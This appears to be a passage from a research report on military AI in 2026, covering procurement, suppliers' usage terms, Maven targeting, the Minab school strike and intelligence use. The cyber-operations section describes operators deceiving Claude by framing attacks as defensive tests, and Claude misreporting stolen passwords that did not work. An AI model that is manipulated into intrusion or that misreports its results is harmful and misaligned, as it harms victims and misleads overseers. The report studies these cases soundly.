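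DoD said that using several suppliers would keep it from becoming dependent on one. According to Fudan University's analysis, this also weakens each company's ability to enforce its own usage policy, because the department can turn to another. But even a fast-tracked switch away from Anthropic was taking about seven months. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that officials were close to finishing the migration.

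### Project Agincourt and buying by results

Project Agincourt concerns drones and other robotic systems. Hegseth created it on 30 September 2026 to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. A small Pentagon office runs the project. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that office will recommend how the armed services should divide their money for autonomy, but the services keep most of the funds and do most of the buying.

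Under the project's approach, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", companies and military units test prototypes together. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a 19 October letter that DoD would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe could choose different mixes of systems, according to MeriTalk.

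Suppose two companies each deliver 50 drones to a unit. In an ordinary purchase, officials would compare the drones with a written requirement, but under the new approach, the drone that did better in an exercise could win an order for thousands. This should expose weak products early, though that depends on what the unit measures. Hits on targets are easy to count, but attacks that a system wrongly recommended and a person stopped may leave no record. The October letter gave no start date for operational testing.

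Project Agincourt is weak evidence of demand for frontier AI in particular. A drone may need only a small vehicle-recognition program that can run without a network connection. The Army's plans under the project include autonomous combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal 2028, and hardware is likely to make up most of their cost.

### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

The administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A president's request has no legal force. Congress normally passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and permits programmes, and an appropriations act, which lets the department commit, or "obligate", money. The department then obligates the money in contracts and pays it out later.

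The administration wanted $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a separate budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most of the new AI money was in this part. MeriTalk reports that the $350 billion included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

| Stage | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request | $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation |
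| Authorisation | The House passed its bill in July. The Senate has only a committee version, and negotiators are working on a compromise |
| Regular appropriations | Committees in both chambers have produced bills of about $1.1 trillion. Neither is law |
| Reconciliation | Congress has not passed a bill, and Republicans disagree about its size |
| Spending | A stopgap law runs to 11 December, largely at 2026 levels |

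According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought a smaller one might pass, but the November elections made that harder because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Congress had not passed any of the regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* reports. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, calls a full year of stopgap funding a distinct possibility. Stopgap laws usually bar DoD from starting new programmes, which would hurt AI projects more than established programmes.

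Senate appropriators have tried to save part of the reconciliation request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, both of which the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. That leaves less than $19 billion of the $69 billion for everything else, so the amount moved can't include the whole $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

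Drones did better, but the Senate bill would still give them far less than the administration requested. The administration wanted to raise the budget of DoD's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion, more than 240 times as much. The $55 billion probably overlaps with most of the $53.6 billion for drones. The Senate bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, which is about 5% of the request but 13 times the group's previous budget.

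The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the administration for using one-off funding to meet long-term needs. Congress approved roughly $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in 2025, but almost a year later DoD had obligated only half of it, leaving about $75 billion not yet committed to contracts.

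In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Madeline Field (2026) finds that the House and Senate defence authorisation bills both promote innovation while trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

### How large a customer the government is

OpenAI had annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. At signing, the contract's $200 million ceiling equalled 2% of a year's revenue, and the amount publicly obligated equalled 0.02%. By September 2026, Axios was reporting, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would make the same ceiling about 0.3%.

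These percentages are rough. Annualised revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it can differ from what a company earns in a year. The agreement now runs for two years, which would halve the yearly share, but OpenAI has other government contracts, and its classified work may be worth more than the public record shows.

The $46 billion for infrastructure looks more substantial. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The government's request equals about 6% of that. If DoD spread the money over four years, its yearly spending would equal about 1.6% of the companies' 2026 total. That total also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses and offices, so the government's share of new AI capacity would be somewhat larger. But Alphabet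 and Amazon have since raised their planned spending, and Congress has not approved the $46 billion.

Private investors are already paying for far more computing capacity than the government has asked for, whereas they would not pay for most munitions plants in the Second World War. DoD could still benefit from owning some computing capacity, because it could then run models on classified data without renting a company's servers. It would also need chips and permission to use the models.

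These comparisons suggest that DoD cannot dictate terms just by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Losing the whole $200 million would barely affect OpenAI. This fits the earlier finding on inventories that a company's response to a war depended on the share of its sales that went to the government.

But the companies want the government as a customer for reasons other than this year's revenue. GSA (2025), the agency that buys for much of the federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1. OpenAI has waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halved its usage charges. It reports that more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. At the normal price, a million licences would cost $180 million a year, which is close to the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. Many agencies would have bought fewer licences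 at full price, so OpenAI is giving up less than that. Even so, a company that charges almost nothing for access probably expects larger orders later, or values the influence and reputation that come with the work.

A contract's value does not reflect the government's power to exclude, compel or regulate a supplier. That power also helps explain why companies that hardly need DoD's money have accepted many of its terms.

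### How suppliers' terms changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but keeps a ban on weapons |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language for AI contracts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to classified use, with exclusions it says are in the contract |
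| April 2026 | Google reportedly agrees to "any lawful government purpose" |
| May 2026 | DoD announces classified agreements for "lawful operational use" |

OpenAI's limits on military use have become narrower at each step. When it won the 2025 agreement, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that its policies prohibited use of its models for "the development or use of weapons". OpenAI emphasised health care, procurement data and cyber defence. By July 2026 its exclusions were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Using a model to help an officer choose a target for an ordinary missile might have broken the 2025 policy, but the 2026 exclusions would probably allow it as long as the officer makes the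 decision.

Google's reported contract with DoD rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Fudan University notes that Google has no veto over lawful government decisions. If Google and DoD disagreed about whether human control was "appropriate" in an operation, Google could complain or perhaps leave, but it couldn't stop the operation. Anthropic refused to allow classified use without binding limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its agreement with DoD broke down.

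The most revealing document may be a version of OpenAI's contract, described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026), in which DoD asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer told The Intercept that this was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that DoD removed it. But a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February records OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number, so the public record doesn't settle whether OpenAI accepted the wording. The request does show that DoD wanted a model that rarely refuses. A contract that allows every lawful use is of limited value to a commander if the model refuses to do the work.

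OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company send engineers to work alongside military commands. It also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section, but their agreements for classified networks may have one. The government has not yet released those agreements. Until it does, outsiders have to trust the companies' descriptions of their own limits.

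### Purchases by other states

China's army publishes some of its procurement notices, and researchers have used them to estimate its demand for AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 records from 2020 and estimated that the army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later study from the same centre, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes won the most contracts, but about three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one were newer suppliers with no reported state ownership.

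The two Chinese samples can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because they cover different kinds of notice and the army doesn't publish its most sensitive purchases. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a widely noticed model that January. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a Chinese unit could use one without signing a contract or accepting a supplier's restrictions. Procurement notices would not show that demand.

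Britain has no company at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic, and some of its spending is meant to make it easier to change suppliers. The first defence contract under a £180 million government scheme gives Arondite, a British start-up, £3.1 million for software that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Arondite keeps the intellectual property. The ministry has also given Palantir a contract worth about £240 million, more than 70 times as much, without a competition. Being able to switch models won't reduce the ministry's dependence on the company that runs the platform.

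NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements, but did not publish the price. The European Union's SAFE programme, created in May 2025, offers members up to €150 billion in loans for defence equipment, including AI. At least 65% of the cost of components must generally come from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely linked countries, a rule that favours European suppliers. The loan total is a poor measure of demand for AI, since governments can also borrow for missiles and ammunition.

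Israel had much of its cloud computing under contract before the war in Gaza. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a government contract worth about $1.2 billion. Israeli officials said at the time that the companies could not refuse service to particular parts of the government. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the attack of 7 October 2023. The increase partly reflects a very low starting point. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports of mass surveillance, which shows that suppliers can sometimes withdraw services during a war.

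Ukraine has gone furthest in linking purchases to results. Its units earn points for strikes that officials confirm on video, then spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. Project Agincourt's leaders have a similar idea. Allies also pay for some of the equipment Ukraine needs. In 2025, the German-American company Auterion won a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones, or roughly $1,500 each. Such kits lock on to a target near the end of a flight and contain nothing like a frontier model.

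### War, rivalry and better models as causes

America's campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, after the 2025 agreements, the January memorandum and President Trump's early-January call for a $1.5 trillion defence budget, so it cannot explain them. Better models are a more plausible reason for the timing. DoD set up a task force on generative AI in mid-2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The task force approved the technology with precautions in December 2024, and the first $200 million agreement followed six months later.

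The costs of fighting Iran are easier to see elsewhere in the budget. The administration asked for a separate $67 billion for operations related to the conflict. The Senate committee wrote that American operations in 2026 had exposed shallow munitions stocks. Its bill includes $47.2 billion for munitions, compared with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences.

Rivalry probably explains more of the long-term requests, including those for AI infrastructure. The Senate committee named China first among the threats its bill addresses. Officials cite rivals to justify almost any defence budget, though, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. China's purchases are better evidence, because its army is buying AI even though the country has not fought a major war since 1979. The army's interest in DeepSeek soon after the January 2025 release also fits the explanation that militaries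 buy AI when models improve.

Israel provides the strongest evidence that fighting itself raises demand for commercial AI, because its military's use rose steeply within six months of the attack. But language models were new then and were also spreading quickly in civilian offices, so some of the increase may not have been due to the war.

Any test of whether war raised demand in the United States also has to allow for commercial growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and September 2026, if the Axios figure is right. DoD's spending on OpenAI's models could therefore have risen sevenfold over those 15 months just by keeping pace with the company's total revenue. Monthly figures from before and after 28 February would be a much better guide, but the department's public totals for GenAI.mil show only how many people have ever used it.

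## Reports of AI use in current wars and intelligence work

Contracts rarely show how soldiers use the AI they receive. Most public knowledge of that use comes from reporters, from unnamed officials and soldiers, and from governments and companies that want the technology to look good. Many of the systems used in Ukraine and Gaza are older or much smaller than frontier models. The American campaign against Iran is the first in which the military reportedly used a leading language model regularly in planning strikes.

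### Shared maps and drone guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's main battlefield system, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on one map. Volunteers began building it years before the full-scale invasion, and the defence ministry later adopted it. The ministry has said its software finds about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video. The same tank could appear in that total several times, and the ministry has not published how often the software is wrong.

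The United States also gave Ukraine a limited version of Maven. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, this version gave Ukrainian commanders a clearer picture of the front but left out sensitive information and the most advanced functions. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue of the US Army called the war Maven's "laboratory". The American military therefore benefited too, because it could test Maven in a major war.

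AI on board drones is mostly used to keep them on target despite jamming. A pilot normally steers by a video link, which Russian jammers often break just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software tracks its image and flies the last few hundred metres without the link. Because a person chose the target, such a drone would not usually count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, has said that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist but that Ukraine has "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices.

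Russia's Lancet drone may be closer to the definition. Vision of Humanity describes an upgraded version that runs object recognition on board and can select targets from categories set before launch. It is unclear how often Russian crews let it do so.

According to Ukrainian figures, drones caused 96% of Russia's 35,551 battlefield casualties in March 2026. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much AI contributed, because they include casualties from drones that people fly by video. It would be more useful to compare hit rates for similar drones with and without AI guidance, under similar jamming.

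Ukrainian units get much of this technology outside ordinary procurement. Charities raise money for drones, volunteer engineers modify them in workshops near the front, and units can spend the points they earn from confirmed strikes. Foreign companies have also donated software. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, offered its service to Ukraine for free in March 2022, and officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers. Donated software doesn't show up as spending, so budgets understate Ukrainian demand.

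This route is fast because the soldier who finds a fault can often talk directly to the engineer who can fix it. But it can bypass the people who would normally write a requirement, test the product and review its legality. Soldiers will notice if a drone misses, but they are less likely to find out that a facial-recognition program has misidentified someone.

### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

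In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender scored each resident by comparing information about them with the characteristics of known militants. At one point it had marked 37,000 people. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets.

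One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked little more than whether the person was a man. He described himself as having "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers also said that the military went on to use Lavender widely after a sample check found it wrong in about 10% of cases. Responsible Statecraft's *US used ‘Claude’ to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* says the Israeli military largely ignored this error rate. If the rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The number of wrongful deaths could be different, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and strikes also killed people who were never on it.

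The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the conditions in international law and the military's directives. The two sides agree that a database of suspected militants existed and that people took part in targeting decisions, but disagree about whether the software chose the names and how much people checked them.

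Six officers with direct experience gave detailed accounts that agreed on the main points. These accounts are substantial evidence of practice in the officers' units, but they can't establish what happened in every unit or throughout the war. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not released any. It also isn't known how often Israeli analysts made mistakes when they drew up such lists without Lavender.

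### How Microsoft enforced its terms

Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 is the clearest case of a supplier enforcing its terms during a war. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the unit.

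Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from reading the unit's files, so it looked at its own business records, including those showing how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The contract and its terms were the same during both reviews, but by the second, journalists had told the company where to look.

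The withdrawal was also narrow, since Microsoft kept its other work with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. Ending the service couldn't stop the surveillance, because the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August story, according to the Guardian.

### How Maven turns data into a ranked target list

The Maven Smart System has been at the centre of American targeting in the war with Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, draws on a description by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. Together with other published accounts, it suggests the following sequence:

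1. **Collecting data.** Maven brings in satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other material, from more than 150 inputs.
2. **Recognising objects.** Machine-learning models label what they find, such as a missile launcher, and give each label a confidence score.
3. **Matching records.** The system compares detections with military databases, which list thousands of known sites and what each one is for.
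4. **Ranking.** A commander asks for a type of target, such as radar stations or command posts, and gets a list in order of importance.
5. **Planning the strike.** For each target, the software suggests a weapon, a unit to fire it and a course of action.
6. **Review.** An officer authorises the strike or sends it to someone more senior.
7. **Assessing damage.** After the attack, the system processes damage reports and can produce a new list.

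A target can be added to the list without a new detection. If analysts classified a compound as a naval headquarters ten years ago, the database can supply both its location and its importance. A high confidence score in the second step would not correct an old entry, because a model can correctly identify a two-storey building in an image without identifying who uses it.

Intelligence staff also keep no-strike lists of places such as schools, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. These lists have the same weakness, because a school that analysts have recorded as a barracks won't be on them.

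### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

American forces reportedly used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, to prepare the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. No public account explains what the model did. It could have summarised intercepts, compared routes or drafted briefings.

More is known about Iran, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. Klare writes that the Pentagon connected Claude to Maven in late 2024 and that commanders could use the two together to generate and rank target lists. Sources told Bloomberg that Claude was central to Maven. Vision of Humanity describes a smaller role, turning intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other models and does not recommend targets itself.

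Defense One argues persuasively that Claude can't have been essential to recognising objects or combining data, since Maven could do both before Claude was added. But an interface can still affect decisions. If an officer asks for the ten most urgent air-defence sites and a language model turns the request into a search, the model could misinterpret the request and leave out a site or put the wrong one first. Nobody has published the records that would show whether this happened.

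The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, before and during the first attack. The Guardian reported that the platform also used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays both reports. The Guardian's claim matters more for oversight because military lawyers are supposed to provide a separate check. It is unclear whether lawyers relied on the software's assessment or even saw it.

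The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits led the Trump administration to announce a ban on the company hours before the bombing began on 28 February, but US forces kept using Claude. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), another account of the Post's reporting, cites two people who said the military would continue until it had a replacement. According to The Decoder, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep the technology if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the military to stop using it. The company has fought its exclusion in court.

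The department's continued use of Claude is strong evidence of demand, because it was politically damaging to keep using a product the department had just called a risk. That use is weaker evidence that Claude was better than its competitors, since Anthropic's model was the first on classified networks and officers in the middle of a campaign would be reluctant to replace any software they used every day.

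On 9 March, in the second week of the campaign, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven's transfer to the Pentagon's chief AI office, as part of a plan to make it a programme with long-term funding. The transfer carried out a strategy from January, so the war may have affected its timing more than the decision itself.

### What the speed figures measure

The US military says it struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April the White House had claimed more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, and the second about 340 a day.

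Neither figure measures how fast people made decisions. Officials had been choosing the first day's targets before the war, and some sites had been in the databases for years. The number of aircraft, missiles and crews also limits how many targets a force can hit. RUSI's analysts write that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI seems to have made the rate possible. They don't estimate how many targets the United States could have struck without AI.

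The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets. Klare lists three of its categories: about 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. That leaves some 8,000 targets in other categories. Reporters found visible damage to civilian buildings.

The best-known efficiency claim comes from a Georgetown University study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which reported that about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises, where staff are not under fire and the organisers know what the targets are. It covers staffing and workload, not how many targets were correct. The study was published in August 2024, before Claude was added to Maven, so a frontier language model can't explain the result.

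The corps set itself a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Vision of Humanity, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), seemingly confirmed that the military had reached this rate in Iran. Cooper said that processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds, but this could describe a single database search. He has also said that people make the final decisions about what to strike.

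### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a research group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Early reports gave 165 to 175 deaths. Many called it a girls' school, but ABC Color's figures include 73 boys and 47 girls.

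The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database that supplies targets.

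In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence for the mistaken strike. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. People were then blaming AI without evidence that the military had used it for this strike, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*.

A later Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry, who asked not to be named, said that the outdated record went into Maven with other possible targets and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on the system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why.

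Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a useful check, though it doesn't prove that version was defective.

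People could also have caught the error. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, whose work includes mapping where civilians are and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. People with direct knowledge said that several teams had lost about 90% of their staff and that Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not required, but they had become routine in recent years.

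According to the available evidence, people entered the wrong classification for the school years before the war, and nobody corrected it. No published evidence shows that a model mistook the school for a barracks, or that Claude had anything to do with this target. Some evidence suggests that AI contributed later, because staff trusted Maven to do a check it did not do and so missed a chance to find the error. This rests on anonymous officials' accounts of an unpublished report, although the officials were in a position to know.

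Similar errors happened before modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had identified the wrong building, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. A wrong database entry can therefore lead to a disaster even when planning is slower. The question for Minab is whether faster planning and fewer reviewers made such a disaster more likely.

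In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also concluded that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, failed to verify it properly and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

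The Pentagon's own findings remained secret in late November, although officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to delay publication until after the elections. The House defence bill would require the department to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. This requirement might have little effect if the department can keep describing the inquiry as unfinished.

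### Whether speed or organisation was to blame

Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Fortune that AI multiplies targeting errors by orders of magnitude, but he gave no error rates (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, worries that the person who approves a strike may feel detached from its consequences if a machine has done the reasoning behind it.

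*Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) describes the use of AI in Iran as the latest stage of a much older effort to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. In 2000, the head of the US Air Combat Command already wanted to reduce that time to less than ten minutes for newly discovered targets. On this view, the pressure for speed predates AI, and AI removed some of the practical limits on speed.

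RUSI's analysts put more weight on people and institutions. They call Minab a human error, caused by a lack of diligence and probably made worse by the cuts to civilian-harm staff. They want commanders, analysts and technicians to answer for it, and worry that talk of machine error would let those people avoid doing so. Jon Lindsay (2026), a former US Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, similarly argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, which can waste advanced technology or make up for weak technology.

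The facts about Minab fit the RUSI and Lindsay accounts better. The military had about nine years to correct its record, not just the last few days before the war. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image. Better software might even have helped, if it had shown the analyst's 2019 note to the people choosing targets.

But if software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, a department also has a reason to employ fewer people. Some of those it no longer needs would have noticed mistakes while doing the slower job. They were never officially overseers, so nobody would count their departure as a cut in oversight. Centcom's leaders both shortened the planning and removed the specialists whose job was to look for civilians. The public evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of those two decisions.

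### Intelligence and cyber operations

Intelligence agencies have more material than their staff can read, which makes language models attractive. RUSI mentions using them to translate and summarize intercepted communications, although data in classified systems is often scattered and incomplete. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Refusals that make sense for the public, such as declining to discuss how a weapon works, can stop analysts from doing their ordinary work.

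Errors in intelligence work are less visible than a missile strike. The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was building a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that year that a system had wrongly marked people as possible militants because their files contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was a list of students taking exams. The officer caught the mistake, but an analyst who couldn't read Arabic might have missed it.

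States can also use a commercial model without the supplier's knowledge. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

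China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. If the account is right, it describes state demand that no budget, contract or usage policy would reveal. The only overseer was the supplier, Anthropic, which detected the activity on its servers after it had begun. Anthropic could not have seen the activity if the group had run an open model on its own machines.

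Governments have also wanted models that companies keep from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it widely, because it judged the model too capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work. That month Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency was using it. The agency is part of DoD, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk weeks earlier.

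If the report is correct, some parts of one department wanted to exclude the company while others wanted to use its newest model. An agency that defends government networks has good reason to want a model that can find flaws before an enemy does. The same flaws are useful for breaking into an enemy's networks, and the public can't know which purpose the agency had. Cyber operations are also harder for outsiders to check than air campaigns, since journalists can visit a bombed school but can't see a secret intrusion.

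### Anonymous sources, official claims and missing baselines

Many articles about Claude's use in Iran depend on the same few people. The Washington Post's report relied on three people familiar with the system, and The Decoder, The News International and Responsible Statecraft all repeated parts of that report, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Anonymous sources may also know one part of a classified system well and the rest only from colleagues, which could explain why reporters got such different descriptions of what Claude does.

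Officials who speak openly have their own reasons for what they emphasise. Cooper and Stanley have praised Maven's speed, and Stanley did so at Palantir's conference. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame for the Minab strike, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials who told the New York Times in March that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause may have been right, but that explanation also suited a department that was buying more AI. People involved in the Minab inquiry may prefer to blame the software, or the cuts to their colleagues' teams, rather than the officers who approved the strike.

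Even perfect reporting from Iran would need a baseline for comparison. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths by spring 2026, about 15% of them (roughly 255) children. Deaths in Minab would account for nearly half of the children killed. Dividing the civilian deaths by the 13,000 US targets in Iran would not give an error rate, because Israel was also bombing Iran and strikes on legitimate targets can kill civilians nearby.

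To judge AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many targets Maven proposed, how often people rejected them, how long those decisions took and how many targets turned out to be wrong. They would also need the same figures from a campaign without Maven. The Pentagon probably has some of the Maven figures in the system's logs, but it may never have collected the figures for comparison.

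## Experiments and surveys on human judgement in military AI use

In an experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong and can count how often people accepted it. Nobody has published such a count for Iran, so experiments are the most direct way to test whether human approval is an effective check on a machine's advice.

An effective reviewer catches bad advice without throwing out good advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give an example of too much trust. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The American warship USS Vincennes shot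 down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft.

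In most test rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.
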